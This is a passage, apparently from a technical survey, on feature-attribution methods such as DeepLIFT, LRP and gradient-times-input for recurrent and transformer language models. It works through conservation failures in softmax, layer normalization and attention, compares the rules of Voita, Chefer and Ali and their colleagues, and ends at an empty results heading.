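For classifiers that end in a softmax or sigmoid, Shrikumar and colleagues advise explaining the logit instead of the probability. Their example is a sigmoid applied to $x_1+x_2$, with a reference of zero for both inputs. At $x_1=50$, $x_2=0$, the output saturates near 1 and $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5. At $x_1=x_2=100$, the output is also near 1, but each input gets 0.25. The score of $x_1$ halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles.

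Unlike the softmax, a logit does not compare classes. A token that adds 2 to every logit scores 2 for each class, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract each token's average contribution over all classes, which makes this token's score zero.

This advice does not help with attention, where a softmax sits inside every head and the explanation has to pass through it.

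### The Rescale rule on a normalization layer

The Rescale rule can fail on the division in a normalization layer, simplified here to $y=x/\lVert x\rVert$. The input (3, 4) has length 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The reference (4, 4) has length 5.657 and gives (0.707, 0.707). The second coordinate is 4 in both cases, but its output is 0.093 higher for the input than for the reference, so its Rescale multiplier is 0.093 divided by zero.

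The rise comes entirely from the first coordinate, whose fall from 4 to 3 shortened the vector. The Rescale rule attributes each change in output to the one input that could have caused it, but every output of a normalization layer or a softmax depends on every input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes an attribution package for R, therefore limits the rule to operations that reduce to a function of one number.

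Using the derivative instead avoids the division by zero but does not remove the error. The second coordinate's change is zero, so its score is zero for any multiplier, and the 0.093 remains unattributed.

A coordinate that changes only slightly is worse. With a reference of (4, 4.001), the second coordinate falls by 0.001 while its output rises by 0.093, so its multiplier is −92.8. If the fall is the sum of contributions of +1 from one token and −1.001 from another, the tokens receive scores of −92.8 and +92.9. The scores still sum to the output change of 0.093, but each is about a thousand times as large as that change.

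There are other ways to handle the division. One is to multiply the ordinary derivatives by the changes in the inputs. Another is to split the layer into elementary steps. Writing $y_2=x_2s$ with $s=1/\lVert x\rVert$ turns it into a product, and each factor can receive its own change times the average of the other factor's two values:

$$C_{x_2}=\tfrac12\,\Delta x_2\,(s+s^0),\qquad C_s=\tfrac12\,\Delta s\,(x_2+x_2^0)$$

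The two shares sum to the change in $y_2$. The share of $s$ then goes back through the square root and the squares, each of which has one input. One can also compute the Shapley values of the whole division, with the two coordinates as players. The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the output $y_2$ at the input (3, 4). In the last column, a constant of $10^{-6}$ under the square root keeps the reference finite.

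| | Reference (4, 4) | Reference (6, 0) | Reference (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in $y_2$ | 0.093 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rescale, coordinate by coordinate | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 |
| Derivative times change | 0.096 and 0 | 0.288 and 0.288 | −0.288 and 0.288 |
| Split into steps | 0.093 and 0 | 0.164 and 0.636 | −719.9 and 720.7 |
| Shapley values | 0.093 and 0 | 0.123 and 0.677 | −0.1 and 0.9 |

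For layer normalization, the derivative works well when the reference is close to the input, but accounts for none of the change in output when the reference is zero. Splitting the computation into steps always conserves relevance. With a zero reference, however, the scale $s$ is 1,000 at the reference and 0.2 at the input, and the two factors receive shares of about 2,000 and −2,000. These almost cancel, and the scores would still pass a conservation check.

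### What the software does

Software for DeepLIFT keeps a list of non-linear operations that have a rule, and every other operation gets its ordinary derivative. Captum, Meta's attribution library for the PyTorch framework, implements only the Rescale rule, not the RevealCancel rule that did best on the digits. Its source code, as of June 2026, treats the parts of a transformer as follows:

| Operation | Treatment in Captum |
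|---|---|
| GELU | Rescale rule |
| SiLU (the Swish function in SwiGLU) | Ordinary derivative |
| Product of two activations, or of two matrices | Each factor's change times the average of the other factor's two values |
| Softmax as a separate module | Rescale rule, position by position |
| Softmax as a function call | Split into steps |
| LayerNorm | Ordinary derivative |
| Attention as one fused operation | Ordinary derivative |

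The product rule is sound. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) with a reference of zero, it assigns 3 to each factor, so the shares sum to the output, 6.

The split softmax is more troublesome. To avoid overflow, Captum subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, and it applies the Rescale rule to this subtraction position by position. In the earlier attention example the scores are 6 and 0. With a reference of 0 for both, the subtraction produces 0 and −6, so the first score's rise of 6 appears as a fall of 6 in the second position. The second score did not change, so the rule attributes none of the attention weight's rise from 0.5 to 0.9975 to either score. If the second score were 0.01 instead of 0, the attributions would have the correct total, but all of it would go to the second score.

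Captum's DeepLIFT keeps ordinary derivatives in LayerNorm and fused attention, and Ali and colleagues identify normalization and attention heads as the main reasons gradients explain transformers badly. In a GELU model that uses both operations in fused form, Captum's DeepLIFT differs from gradient-times-difference only at the GELU. Inseq, a toolkit for explaining text generation, wraps Captum's methods and inherits these choices.

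tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a toolkit that analyses DNA models, measures what a missing rule costs. The model is a convolutional network that predicts where a protein binds along a DNA sequence, and its output passes through a layer that multiplies each logit by its softmax probability. Without a rule for that layer, the scores missed the change in output by 0.66 to 1.40 across 20 reference sequences. With the Rescale rule registered for it, the gap shrank to about $10^{-7}$, the limit of numerical precision.

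But the registered layer contains a softmax, so each of its outputs depends on all the logits. The near-perfect total shows only that every change in output was attributed to some input, and the normalization example shows how it can be attributed to the wrong one.

Captum's softmax rule has also violated conservation. Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init* reposts a report from a user who ran DeepLIFT on BERT with an earlier version of Captum. The gap between the summed scores and the change in output was −1.93. After the user rewrote the softmax as a separate module so that Captum would apply its rule, the gap on the same inputs was −12,386,754. A likely cause is division by near-zero changes in attention scores. Some earlier versions of Captum also subtracted the average from the softmax's multipliers, which breaks conservation, but the current code does not.

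### Shapley values through a series of layers

If each layer's own Shapley values replaced the position-by-position ratios, an unchanged input would always get a score of zero, and a barely changed input would get a proportionately small score. With the reference (4, 4.001), the second coordinate's multiplier for $y_2$ would be 0.08 instead of −92.8.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee generalize the Rescale rule to a chain of models, each taking the previous one's output as its input, in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021). Their method first attributes the last model's output to that model's inputs. It divides each score by the change in that input to get a multiplier, uses the multipliers to weight the attributions of the model before, and repeats this back to the start of the chain. Any attribution method works for a model in the chain if it approximates Shapley values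 and its scores sum to the change in that model's output. The paper uses the Rescale rule for neural networks, exact Shapley values for linear models and a dedicated algorithm for decision trees.

In principle a softmax or a normalization layer could be one such link, but computing exact Shapley values for a general function of $n$ inputs requires evaluating it on $2^n$ combinations of actual and reference inputs, and a normalization layer in a language model has thousands of inputs. The chain is also an approximation, because multiplying the Shapley values of the links does not generally give the Shapley values of the whole network.

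Shapley values are the only attribution that satisfies certain fairness requirements, but using them still involves arbitrary choices. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the same prediction can have several Shapley values, depending on how they use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* proves that transformers cannot represent a function that adds up one term per input. Attribution scores can still sum to a transformer's output on a given text, but they do not reliably predict the output when some of the tokens are missing.

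### Choosing the reference

The meaning of the scores depends on the reference. The small network from the previous section, with two hidden neurons, has an output of 10 at $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$. At the reference (0, 0) the output is 2, and the scores are 6 and 2, the same as under the epsilon rule. The remaining 2, which the bias absorbed under the epsilon rule, is now the reference output.

With a reference of (0, 2), the output is 8. The weighted sum in the first hidden neuron rises from −1 to 4 and its activation rises from 0 to 4, so its multiplier is 4/5 = 0.8. The second neuron stays active and has a multiplier of 1. The inputs then score 4.4 and −2.4, which sum to the output's change of 2. The score of $x_2$ has changed sign, but both scores are correct because $x_2$ raised the output relative to 0, while its lower value reduced the output relative to 2.

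Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference input by asking what the difference should be measured against. For images of digits, they used a black image. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over several shuffles. Gradient-times-input implicitly uses an input of zeros as its reference.

No equally natural background exists for text, and the usual candidates differ in what they mean to the model:

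- **Zero embeddings**, Captum's default when the user supplies nothing, correspond to no word. In a model without bias terms or added position vectors, they produce a logit of zero for every token, so DeepLIFT's total equals the logit, as in LRP. They are also the reference at which the normalization example produced scores of ±720.
- **A padding token** is a real vocabulary entry, but models normally ignore padding positions during training, so its embedding may carry little meaning in the middle of a sentence.
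- **A mask token** stands for a missing word in models like BERT, which learn to fill it in. Many text-generating models have no such token.

If a token appears at the same position in both the input and the reference, its embedding is unchanged, so its DeepLIFT score is exactly zero, however much the model relies on it.

DeepExplainer, part of the SHAP library for Shapley-based explanations, averages DeepLIFT scores over a set of background samples instead of relying on a single reference. The averaged scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on those samples. According to the notes in SHAP's code, about 100 samples give a good estimate of that average and 1,000 give a very good one. The scores still depend on the choice of background set, and averaging does not correct a faulty propagation rule for a layer.

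The choice of reference also affects tests of faithfulness. A deletion test replaces tokens with a neutral value and records the drop in output, so the neutral value is the test's reference. DeepLIFT with that same reference explains nearly the same quantity that the test measures, while DeepLIFT with zero embeddings, or LRP, explains a different one. A comparison of the methods on a language model can therefore depend on the experimenter's choice of replacement token as well as on the rules.

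## 2017 to 2021: first attempts on recurrent and attention models

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent. They read a text one word at a time and updated a memory vector at each step. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other activations, controlled what entered and left the memory. The epsilon and alpha-beta rules do not cover products of activations, because they divide relevance among the terms of a sum. To apply LRP to these models, researchers had to decide how much relevance each factor should get.

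### Gates and signals

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied LRP to a recurrent translation model with attention, trained on 1.25 million Chinese-English sentence pairs. For a product $z=u_1u_2$, they divided the relevance in proportion to the values of the factors:

$$R_{u_1}=\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}\,R_z,\qquad R_{u_2}=\frac{u_2}{u_1+u_2}\,R_z$$

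The shares sum to $R_z$, so the rule conserves relevance. But the network multiplies the factors, so it never computes the sum in the denominator. With factors of 0.9 and −0.8, that sum is 0.1, and one unit of relevance is split into 9 and −8.

Ding and colleagues offered only case studies as evidence. In one, the model left a source word untranslated. The attention weights pointed to that word, while the relevance scores were higher for the end-of-sentence marker. They took this as a sign that attention weights alone cannot explain such errors, but they did not check whether the relevance scores were right.

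Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, worked with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network in which one factor of each product is always a gate $g$, usually the output of a sigmoid. The other factor, the signal $s$, carries the content. They give the gate nothing:

$$R_g=0,\qquad R_s=R_z$$

Later papers call this rule signal-take-all. It conserves total relevance because it assigns all of the product's relevance to the signal, and it needs no division.

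The gate still affects the scores because it scales the product in the forward pass. Suppose a neuron adds two products whose signals are both 0.8 and whose gates are 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.72 and 0.08, so the epsilon rule gives the first nine times as much relevance as the second, and each signal receives all of its product's relevance. In terms of gradients, the rule for products detaches the gate, treating $g$ as a constant. The derivative of $gs$ with respect to $s$ is then $g$, and multiplying it by $s$ gives back the whole product.

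Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, also derived the rule from deep Taylor decomposition. They model the relevance of the product as

$$\hat R(z_g,z_s)=\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the sums that feed the gate and the signal, and $c$ is a constant. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so this expression vanishes only at $z_s=0$. The nearest root therefore leaves $z_g$ unchanged, and the gate's first-order term is zero. The signal's term matches the output exactly only if the signal does not saturate. At $z_s=2$ it is proportional to 2, while $\tanh(2)$ is 0.96. For ordinary LSTMs the derivation therefore supports giving the gate nothing, but not the exact amount that the signal receives.

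### Four rules that conserve and how they performed

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared signal-take-all with three other ways to split a product and with gradient-times-input. In one test, they trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to read a sequence of numbers and subtract one of them from another. They then measured how much of the relevance, in absolute value, fell on those two numbers.

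The other test used an LSTM that rated film reviews. Out of 1,849 sentences, they took those the model had classified correctly, deleted up to three words from each in order of relevance, and recorded the loss of accuracy. They scaled the result so that random deletion scores 0 and a form of leave-one-out, which sets one word's embedding to zero, scores 100. The gate and signal columns below show how each method divides one unit of relevance between a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8.

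| Method | Gate | Signal | Relevance on the right numbers | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the values | 9 | −8 | 15% | 15 |
| Proportional to the absolute values | 0.53 | 0.47 | 15% | −1 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 42% | −3 |
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 | 99% | 97 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1 | 1 | 98% | 66 |

All four LRP rules conserve relevance, yet three of them did little or no better than chance on the film reviews, so conservation was not enough to make a method faithful here. Gradient-times-input beat those three easily, even though it doubles the relevance of every product. It passed the subtraction test because the network as a whole had learned a linear function, for which gradient-times-input is exact. The gap between 97 and 66 favours signal-take-all, but the two methods also treat the tanh functions differently, so it doesn't isolate the effect of conservation.

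These numbers come from the group that proposed signal-take-all, but a separate group's paper, *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), provides some support. It applied LRP to LSTMs with no relevance for the gates. Its subject-verb agreement task checks whether the word with the highest score is the noun that determines the verb's form. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, LRP and DeepLIFT did best on that task, both with signal-take-all at the products. The comparison supports signal-take-all but did not include the proportional rule.

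*RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that a network can use its gates while they receive no relevance, which "may lead to inconsistencies". If a word such as "not" acted on the output only by closing a gate, signal-take-all would give the word a score of zero. The effect is rarely this extreme in a standard LSTM, because every word feeds both the gates and the signal. Arras, Osman and colleagues explained the negative verdict for 213 phrases like "not good" and found an average score of 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* proposes rewiring the network so that the input reaches the memory only through the signal, but this works only for new networks, not for explaining an existing one.

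Attention weights resemble gates because they lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the values. CP-LRP later treated them as gates. The two earlier schemes handled them differently.

### Voita and colleagues: a Taylor expansion with a shared constant

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, extended LRP to transformers by replacing the awkward operations with a first-order Taylor expansion. For a function $f$ of $n$ inputs, the term that belongs to input $i$ is

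$$z_i=\frac1n f(\hat x)+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(x_i-\hat x_i)$$

The expansion takes the derivative at the actual input $x$ and uses the zero vector as the reference $\hat x$, so its second part is gradient-times-input. The first part, the zero-order term, is the function's value at zero. It cannot be attributed to any particular input, so it is split equally among all of them. The method applies this formula to the softmax, layer normalization and residual additions, then feeds the terms into the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. Because that rule normalizes the terms, total relevance is conserved even when the expansion is a poor approximation.

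The approximation can be very poor for a softmax. In the earlier attention example, with matching scores of 6 and 0, each score starts with 0.25, and the gradient part adds 0.015 to the first and nothing to the second. The terms sum to 0.515, about half the attention weight they should equal. After normalization, the scores receive 51% and 49% of the relevance, even though the second score equals its reference value of zero.

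In the earlier normalization example with input (3, 4), the terms for the second output are −0.288 and 0.288. They cancel, so the epsilon rule would divide by almost zero. The alpha-beta rule conserves relevance exactly, but only because it drops the negative term and gives all the relevance to the second input.

Voita and colleagues used the scheme to compare how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and on the words it has already produced. The comparison is possible because conservation keeps the total relevance fixed. They trained English-French transformers on between 1 and 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the scores over 1,000 pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation went on. When they replaced the words already produced with the start of an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply, even after a single random token. This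 fits earlier reports that translation models can "hallucinate", or write fluent text unconnected to the source. The drop was smallest in models trained by scoring whole candidate translations, a method already known to reduce hallucination.

Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer tokens. During training, the source's share fell, then rose, then settled. The scores were close to their final values after about 20,000 batches.

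These patterns are plausible and partly agree with independent findings, which supports the method. But the paper contains no perturbation test, and Voita and colleagues chose $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ after judging the patterns in heatmaps made with $\alpha=\beta=\frac12$ unreasonable. Sixt and colleagues also showed that under rules like this one, which keep only positive terms, the relevance scores gradually stop depending on which output they started from.

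### Chefer and colleagues: both factors, then a correction

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, send relevance through both factors of a matrix product. Their general rule is gradient-times-input for one layer, divided by the layer's output:

$$R_j=\sum_i x_j\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is output $i$ of the layer and $R_i$ is its relevance. For a sum, the formula is the proportional rule. For a product, it gives each factor the full relevance, as gradient-times-input does. Chefer and colleagues prove that the total relevance doubles for matrix products in general.

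They restore the total with a normalization step. If $S$ is the total relevance that enters the layer, and $S_u$ and $S_v$ are the totals that the rule gives to the two inputs $u$ and $v$, the corrected scores of $u$ are

$$\bar R^{u}=R^{u}\,\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,\frac{S}{S_u}$$

and the scores of $v$ follow the same pattern. In a matrix product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $S$, so the correction halves every score. For the matrices as wholes, this is the equal split that the uniform rule of AttnLRP later made explicit.

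Residual additions need the correction for a different reason. They already conserve total relevance, but Chefer and colleagues report that individual scores can become enormous when the two terms nearly cancel. Suppose a residual stream holds (100, 2) and a block adds (−99, 3), giving (1, 5), and that the relevance of the result is also (1, 5). Dividing this relevance in proportion to the two terms assigns (100, 2) to the stream and (−99, 3) to the block, which still sums to 6.

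| | First entry | Second entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance entering | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Direct path, before correction | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| Block, before correction | −99 | 3 | −96 |
| Direct path, after correction | 3.03 | 0.06 | 3.09 |
| Block, after correction | 3.00 | −0.09 | 2.91 |

Before the correction, the scores sum to 6, but the 100 and the −99 are far larger than the scores of the second entry, which held five sixths of the relevance. The 100 and the −99 then go to different tokens, since the block collects its input from other positions. The correction makes the scores smaller and keeps the total at 6, so both versions pass a conservation check. However, it also reverses the sign of every score in the block, and the second entry, which started with 5 units, ends with −0.03.

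Large cancelling terms are harmless as long as relevance stays proportional to activation, as it does under the plain proportional rule in a ReLU network. If the sum shrinks, its relevance shrinks with it, which offsets the division by a smaller number. Other rules break this proportionality, so a sum close to zero can have a sizeable relevance. If the block in the example had added −99.9 instead of −99 and the first entry's relevance had stayed at 1, the scores would have been 1,000 and −999, about ten times larger after a change of less than 1% in one activation.

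Chefer and colleagues do not use the relevance at the input as their explanation. For each attention head they multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight. They keep the positive products and average them over the heads. The identity matrix $I$, added to represent the residual connection, completes one matrix per block, and they multiply these matrices across all $B$ blocks:

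$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)})^+\big],\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$$

The scores come from the row of $C$ that belongs to the position the classifier reads. The method conserves relevance as it propagates backward through the layers, but the scores no longer sum to the output after clipping, averaging and multiplying.

"Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" (2021) tested its method on an image transformer with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, masking 10% to 90% of the pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. With the most relevant pixels masked first, where lower is better, the method scored 17.0. Attention rollout, which multiplies the raw attention matrices and ignores the class being explained, scored 20.1. LRP carried down to the pixels, with a rule that keeps positive terms, scored 41.9.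 This version of LRP gave almost the same result whichever class it explained, as the convergence argument predicts. Stopping LRP at the last attention layer gave 19.6.

On film reviews with a BERT model, their scores matched the passages human annotators marked better than those of the other methods. The comparison did not include gradient-times-input. Replacing the attention gradients with the attention weights raised the masking score only from 17.0 to 18.2, so the gradients were not the main source of the advantage.

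### The later verdict

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left both schemes out of their tests in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, arguing that the schemes do not conserve relevance layer by layer inside attention and lead to numerical instabilities. They cite AttnLRP for the instabilities and report no measurements of their own. The two papers come from overlapping teams that develop competing LRP rules.

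The criticism applies more strongly to the scheme of Chefer and colleagues than to that of Voita and colleagues. Chefer and colleagues describe the instability themselves, and their proof of conservation applies to the scores after normalization, so the conserved total comes from normalization rather than from their propagation rule. In the scheme of Voita and colleagues, every share lies between zero and one, so scores cannot explode as they do in the residual example, but relevance can still disappear when no term is positive. Voita and colleagues also describe the rest of the attention layer as linear, although it multiplies attention weights by values and both vary. Conservation may fail at this product.

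The main comparisons come from teams testing their own methods, so independent tests would help. Chefer and colleagues found their method better than earlier LRP variants. Ali and colleagues then found their own CP-LRP better than a later method by Chefer's group, and Achtibat and colleagues found their own AttnLRP better than all of these.

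## 2022: where gradient-times-input loses relevance in attention and layer normalization

Chefer and colleagues rescale relevance after a rule has doubled or distorted it. Ali and colleagues, a team that shares Lior Wolf with that earlier work, look instead for the operations that lose relevance in the first place. They start from gradient-times-input and use the chain rule to write it as a propagation rule from a component's outputs $y_j$ to its inputs $x_i$:

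$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each score $R$ is a value times the derivative of the model's output $f$ with respect to that value. If the input scores and output scores of every component have the same sum, the whole network conserves relevance. Linear layers without biases meet this condition. Layer normalization violates it almost completely, and attention heads violate it by an amount that depends on the text.

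### Layer normalization

The analysis covers the core of the operation, centering and division, and leaves out the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\tilde x_i=x_i-\mathbb{E}[x],\qquad y_i=\frac{\tilde x_i}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

Centering is linear and has no constant term, so it conserves relevance. The division does not, because $s$ also depends on the input. Its derivative has two parts:

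$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde x_i}=\frac{\delta_{ij}}{s}-\frac{\tilde x_i\tilde x_j}{N s^3}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of values that the layer normalizes together. Multiplying by $\tilde x_i$ and summing over $i$ turns the first part into $y_j$ and the second into $y_j\,\mathrm{Var}[x]/s^2$. Every output therefore hands back the same fraction of its relevance:

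$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_j R(y_j)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.000001$, about one millionth of the relevance survives. For half of it to survive, the variance would have to be as small as $\varepsilon$.

Euler's theorem gives the same result without algebra. A normalization layer is homogeneous of degree zero, apart from the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$, so the products of input and gradient must sum to about zero. Geometrically, moving along the input vector only rescales it and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to the input and their dot product, which is the score, is about zero.

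Individual scores can be large even when they sum to zero. For example, $x=(3,3,1,1)$ has mean 2 and variance 1, so layer normalization gives $y=(1,1,-1,-1)$. If the rest of the model computes $f=5y_1+y_2=6$, the relevance of $y$ is $(5,1,0,0)$, and gradient-times-input turns it into $(6,-6,0,0)$ for $x$. The 6 and the −6 can then be passed to different tokens in the layers below, so gradient-times-input still produces a ranking even though the total relevance is lost.

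This loss of relevance can also reverse the sign of the total. In a model that normalizes before every block and once more before the unembedding, the last normalization leaves a total of about zero on the residual stream. If the final block's output holds +3 of this, the rest of the stream holds −3. Propagating the +3 back through the block's own normalization reduces it to about zero, so only the −3 remains. In such a model, blocks that raise the logit therefore lower the sum of the input scores.

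### Attention heads

For an attention head, Ali and colleagues write each output as a weighted sum of tokens:

$$y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'}e^{q_{i'j}}},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_K}}\,x_i^\top W_KW_Q^\top x'_j$$

The tokens $x_i$ supply the keys and values, and the tokens $x'_j$ supply the queries. In self-attention, both sets of tokens come from the same text. The value matrix is missing because one can treat it as a separate linear layer.

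Scaling every token by a factor $\lambda$ close to 1 shows what goes wrong. The $x_i$ in the sum grows in proportion to $\lambda$ and contributes exactly $y_j$, the amount that conservation requires. The matching score $q_{ij}$ contains two tokens, so it grows in proportion to $\lambda^2$, and the softmax turns this growth into a shift of attention towards the tokens with the higher scores. The shift adds a second term:

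$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between matching scores and token vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. The factor of 2 appears because the keys and the queries each contribute one covariance. Ali and colleagues assume that scores and tokens have mean zero, but the two extra terms in their proof are covariances even without this assumption, so the equation holds generally.

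Gradient-times-input breaks conservation in an attention head when the tokens that match the query better also differ in content, in a direction that affects the output. Ali and colleagues expect this to be common, because the matching score is computed from the token. The violation disappears when all scores are equal, when all tokens carry the same content, or when one token has nearly all the attention.

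Two tokens with one-number values are enough to show the size of the effect. Here the head's output is the quantity to explain:

| Matching scores | Values | Output | Extra term | Sum of gradient-times-input scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 3.64 | +1.26 | 4.90 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 and 4 | 1.36 | −1.26 | 0.10 |
| 6 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 3.99 | +0.09 | 4.08 |

The first head gets a third too much relevance, while the second keeps only 7%. Errors like these leave some heads over- or underrepresented. The last row uses the matching scores from the earlier saturated softmax example, where gradient-times-input misses most of the effect of the score of 6. It still conserves relevance to within about 2% there, so a small conservation error in a head doesn't show that the gradient has captured the effect of the matching scores.

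### Two quantities held constant

Both remedies treat a troublesome factor as a constant while computing the explanation. In attention, the factor is the weight $p_{ij}$. The head then becomes a linear layer that mixes tokens, and the proportional rule applies:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_ip_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j),\qquad R(x'_j)=0$$

This is the signal-take-all rule from LSTMs, with the attention weight as the gate, and Ali and colleagues cite the LSTM work to justify it. In the first row of the table, the two tokens now get relevances of 3.52 and 0.12, which sum to the output.

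In normalization, the constant is the factor $1/s$. Only the centering remains, which is also linear:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij}-\frac1N)}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j}-\frac1N)}\,R(y_j)$$

For $x=(3,3,1,1)$ this gives scores of $(10.5,-1.5,-1.5,-1.5)$, which sum to 6. The third and fourth entries receive negative scores, although $f$ depends only on $y_1$ and $y_2$, because they raise the mean that the layer subtracts. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so the same remedy passes each entry's relevance through unchanged. AttnLRP later derived this identity rule for normalization layers from a Taylor expansion.

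Standard LayerNorm computes the mean and variance over the entries of one token's vector. Ali and colleagues instead define them "over all activations of the corresponding channel", possibly including the minibatch, and let $N$ be the number of tokens. Read literally, this definition normalizes each feature across the positions of the text, which is closer to batch normalization.

The surviving fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$ is the same whether normalization runs over one token's features or over one feature across tokens, since the derivation needs only $N$ numbers with a mean and a variance. The two readings differ in where relevance is lost. If the four numbers in the example are entries of one token's vector, gradient-times-input gives that token a total of 0, and the remedy gives it 6. If they are one feature of four different tokens, gradient-times-input gives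 the tokens 6, −6, 0 and 0, and the remedy moves relevance between tokens. The text models in the experiments are versions of BERT, which normalizes each token's vector separately, so the constant scale in those models presumably follows the standard definition.

### Detaching, and why it returns LRP scores

Neither formula needs code of its own. Automatic differentiation libraries such as PyTorch have a `detach()` function, which keeps a number's value in the forward pass but blocks the gradient from flowing through it. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the normalization scale, then run ordinary gradient-times-input. For the normalization example:

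```python
import torch

x = torch.tensor([3., 3., 1., 1.], requires_grad=True)
w = torch.tensor([5., 1., 0., 0.])

def scores(constant_scale):
    s = (1e-6 + x.var(unbiased=False)).sqrt()
    if constant_scale:
        s = s.detach()
    f = (w * (x - x.mean()) / s).sum()      # 6 in both cases
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(f, x)
    return x.detach() * grad

scores(False)   # about  6.0, -6.0,  0.0,  0.0   sum 0
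scores(True)    # about 10.5, -1.5, -1.5, -1.5   sum 6
```

In an attention head the change is a single line, with `weights.detach() @ values` in place of `weights @ values`.

Ali and colleagues mention the equivalence with LRP in passing, and Arras and colleagues prove it in their 2025 comparison of attribution methods. The proof works backwards from the output, as it does for ReLU networks. Suppose the relevance of a layer's output $z$ equals $z$ times its derivative, written $z\,dz$.

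A product $z=p\,v$ with $p$ detached works like the LSTM gate: the value's score is $v\,(p\,dz)=z\,dz$, the whole relevance of the product, and $p$ receives nothing. For a linear layer $z_j=\sum_i z_iw_{ij}+b_j$, the derivative of each input is $\sum_j w_{ij}\,dz_j$, so its score is

$$R_i=z_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,dz_j=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

which is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0$. A normalization layer with a detached scale is linear and falls under the same case. Each step hands the layer below a relevance of the form "value times derivative", so the argument repeats down to the embeddings. The division by $z_j$ exists only on paper. The program never performs it, so the method needs no stabilizing constant, which would otherwise absorb some relevance.

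LXT, the LRP library that accompanies AttnLRP, propagates relevance explicitly instead of using detaching. It divides the relevance of a module's output by the output plus a small constant, backpropagates the result through the module and multiplies by the inputs, which is correct only if the module is linear. The backward pass then carries relevance instead of derivatives, so even the addition in a residual connection needs a special function, because an ordinary addition would pass the full relevance to both branches. Detaching requires no change to additions.

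Detaching also makes the backward pass shorter. On SST-2, an explanation took 0.012 seconds with both remedies and 0.017 seconds with plain gradient-times-input, compared with 0.024 seconds for the prediction.

The proof does not cover the GELU, whose derivative differs from the ratio of its output to its input. Ali and colleagues used the plain gradient for the GELU and the rest of the MLP, so each GELU still passes back too much or too little relevance, depending on its input. Arras and colleagues count this as an omission in the early implementations. The identity rule for GELU, which corrects the error, came into use a little later.

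### Results on nine datasets

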